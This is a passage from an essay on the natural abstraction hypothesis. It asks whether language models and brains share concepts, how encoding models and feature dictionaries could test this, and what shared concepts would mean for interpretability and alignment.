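**A linear map can make different systems look alike.** Suppose a site in the brain has an activity of 1 for animate nouns and 0 for inanimate ones. One model's hidden state contains a number with the same values. Another model's contains two numbers, which are 5 and 4 for animate nouns and 3 and 3 for inanimate ones. A regression can predict the site's activity perfectly from either model, because subtracting the second model's numbers also gives 1 and 0. Yet the second model may never perform that subtraction or treat animate nouns as a group. A regression with thousands of numbers to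 combine has far more freedom, and Gröger and colleagues note that such fits may fail to identify genuinely brain-like models.

One reply is that a linear map can't extract information that is absent, so if the regression works on new sentences and outperforms one based on simple features, the hidden states must contain something relevant. Knowing that a direction for "animate" exists is also useful to interpretability researchers, even if they haven't yet shown that the model uses it.

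Representational similarity analysis, which does not fit a map, would complement regression well, though the disputes over the Platonic hypothesis show that its results also depend on the number of items compared and the choice of measure. Choosing sentences on which models agree or disagree, as Hosseini and colleagues did, can also reveal more than a single regression score.

The strongest of these objections to the natural abstraction hypothesis is that models may inherit their concepts from human text. Even if researchers found exactly the same anticipation of "cake" in a brain and a model, they would still need to show that the model hadn't learned the concept from people. Inheritance matters much less for understanding current language models, and may even help, because training on human text favors human concepts whether or not they are natural.

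### What interpretability would gain

The most immediate benefit would be better labels for features. If a feature corresponds to a human concept with clear boundaries, researchers may be able to identify it from a few of the texts that activate it most. If it could stand for any of many similar concepts, a label such as "accounting" might fit every text they had read but fail on the next one. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 plans for "accountant" with ordinary features for that word, which suggests that researchers can use existing labels to recognise some of the words a model plans to write.

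A second benefit would be fewer features with no human counterpart. Researchers may overlook such features or give them misleading names, because people have no suitable concept to compare them with. The small model that used sums of waves to add numbers on a clock face is a mild example, since mathematicians understand waves but few would have expected to find them there. The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for concepts that people haven't discovered, and one commenter compares this to cultures that had no concept of zero. But the hypothesis suggests that people could learn these concepts, unless they are too complicated for a human brain.

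Interpretability methods might also carry over between models. Huh and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers joined part of one network to part of another, sometimes with just a linear map between them, and the combination worked well. A probe for "something edible" might also transfer from one model to the next, so researchers wouldn't have to start again with every release. But Koepke and colleagues warn that many demonstrations of this kind come from restricted settings, such as pictures from 100 known categories.

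Another limit is that shared concepts would help more with reading models than with controlling them. In Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments, a method for reading the coming rhyme at the line break would have worked in several models, but a method for changing it there would have worked only in Gemma 3 27B.

Some of these benefits would remain if abstractions were useful but not unique. The commenter who drew that distinction is still optimistic, because a model might learn many sets of concepts, including the human ones, which researchers could search for. They would need a reliable way to check each match, since they could no longer assume the first plausible label was correct.

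### Testing the hypothesis on brains and models together

In the same discussion, another commenter proposed using brain imaging to compare human and AI concepts. The idea came from Shinkareva and colleagues (2011), who recorded people's brain activity as they looked at words for tools and dwellings, and at drawings of the same things. For 8 of the 12 participants, a classifier trained on the other participants' responses to the words could reliably tell tools from dwellings in that person's responses to the drawings. The commenter suggested testing whether a mapping between a person's representations and an AI system's could similarly find the system's concept of "cat" from the person's.

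The encoding models described earlier come close to this, but they usually use whole hidden states. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction about them from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the representation that models are converging on, whatever moves models towards it should also make them fit brain activity better. The evidence for this is mixed. Even clear evidence would not specifically support natural abstractions, because better models could fit brain activity better simply by learning more from human text.

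A sharper test would use individual features from a model, taken from a dictionary such as the one Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3. Researchers could group the features by how clearly people can label them, then use each group to predict the brain activity of people reading the same sentences as the model. If the hypothesis is right, clearly labelled features should predict brain activity better than equally common features that nobody can label. The comparison would have to control for word frequency and fixed word embeddings, because features for common, concrete words are probably also easier to label.

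Researchers could study anticipation using the sentences by Wang and colleagues that lead to "baby" or to an animate noun. They could measure which features are active just before the expected noun and test whether those features predict brain activity at that moment. When several nouns are likely, features for broad categories should predict this activity better than features for particular words, and the gap should shrink when one noun is nearly certain. Looking for this pattern would test the prediction drawn from natural latents, but finding it would not rule out inheritance.

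*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) argues that most recent methods for extracting concepts or aligning representations implicitly assume that the data come from a shared underlying source. A method that looks for shared concepts may therefore find them partly because of that assumption. Running the same method on a model with random weights, or on one trained on proteins, would show how much it finds when there is little to share.

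### Having a concept and using it

Even if human and model concepts matched perfectly, we still wouldn't know what a model does with them. For example, a model could represent "accountant" and still write "a" instead of "an", as smaller Qwen-3 models sometimes did.

This limits how much natural abstractions could help with AI alignment, which was Wentworth's reason for starting the project. It would be much easier to specify what people want if AI systems represented the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, in the same way people do. But a commenter on his proposal doubts that this extends to concepts like justice, which may depend on human instincts and history as much as on anything in the world. Even a system that understood justice exactly as people do might ignore it when making decisions.
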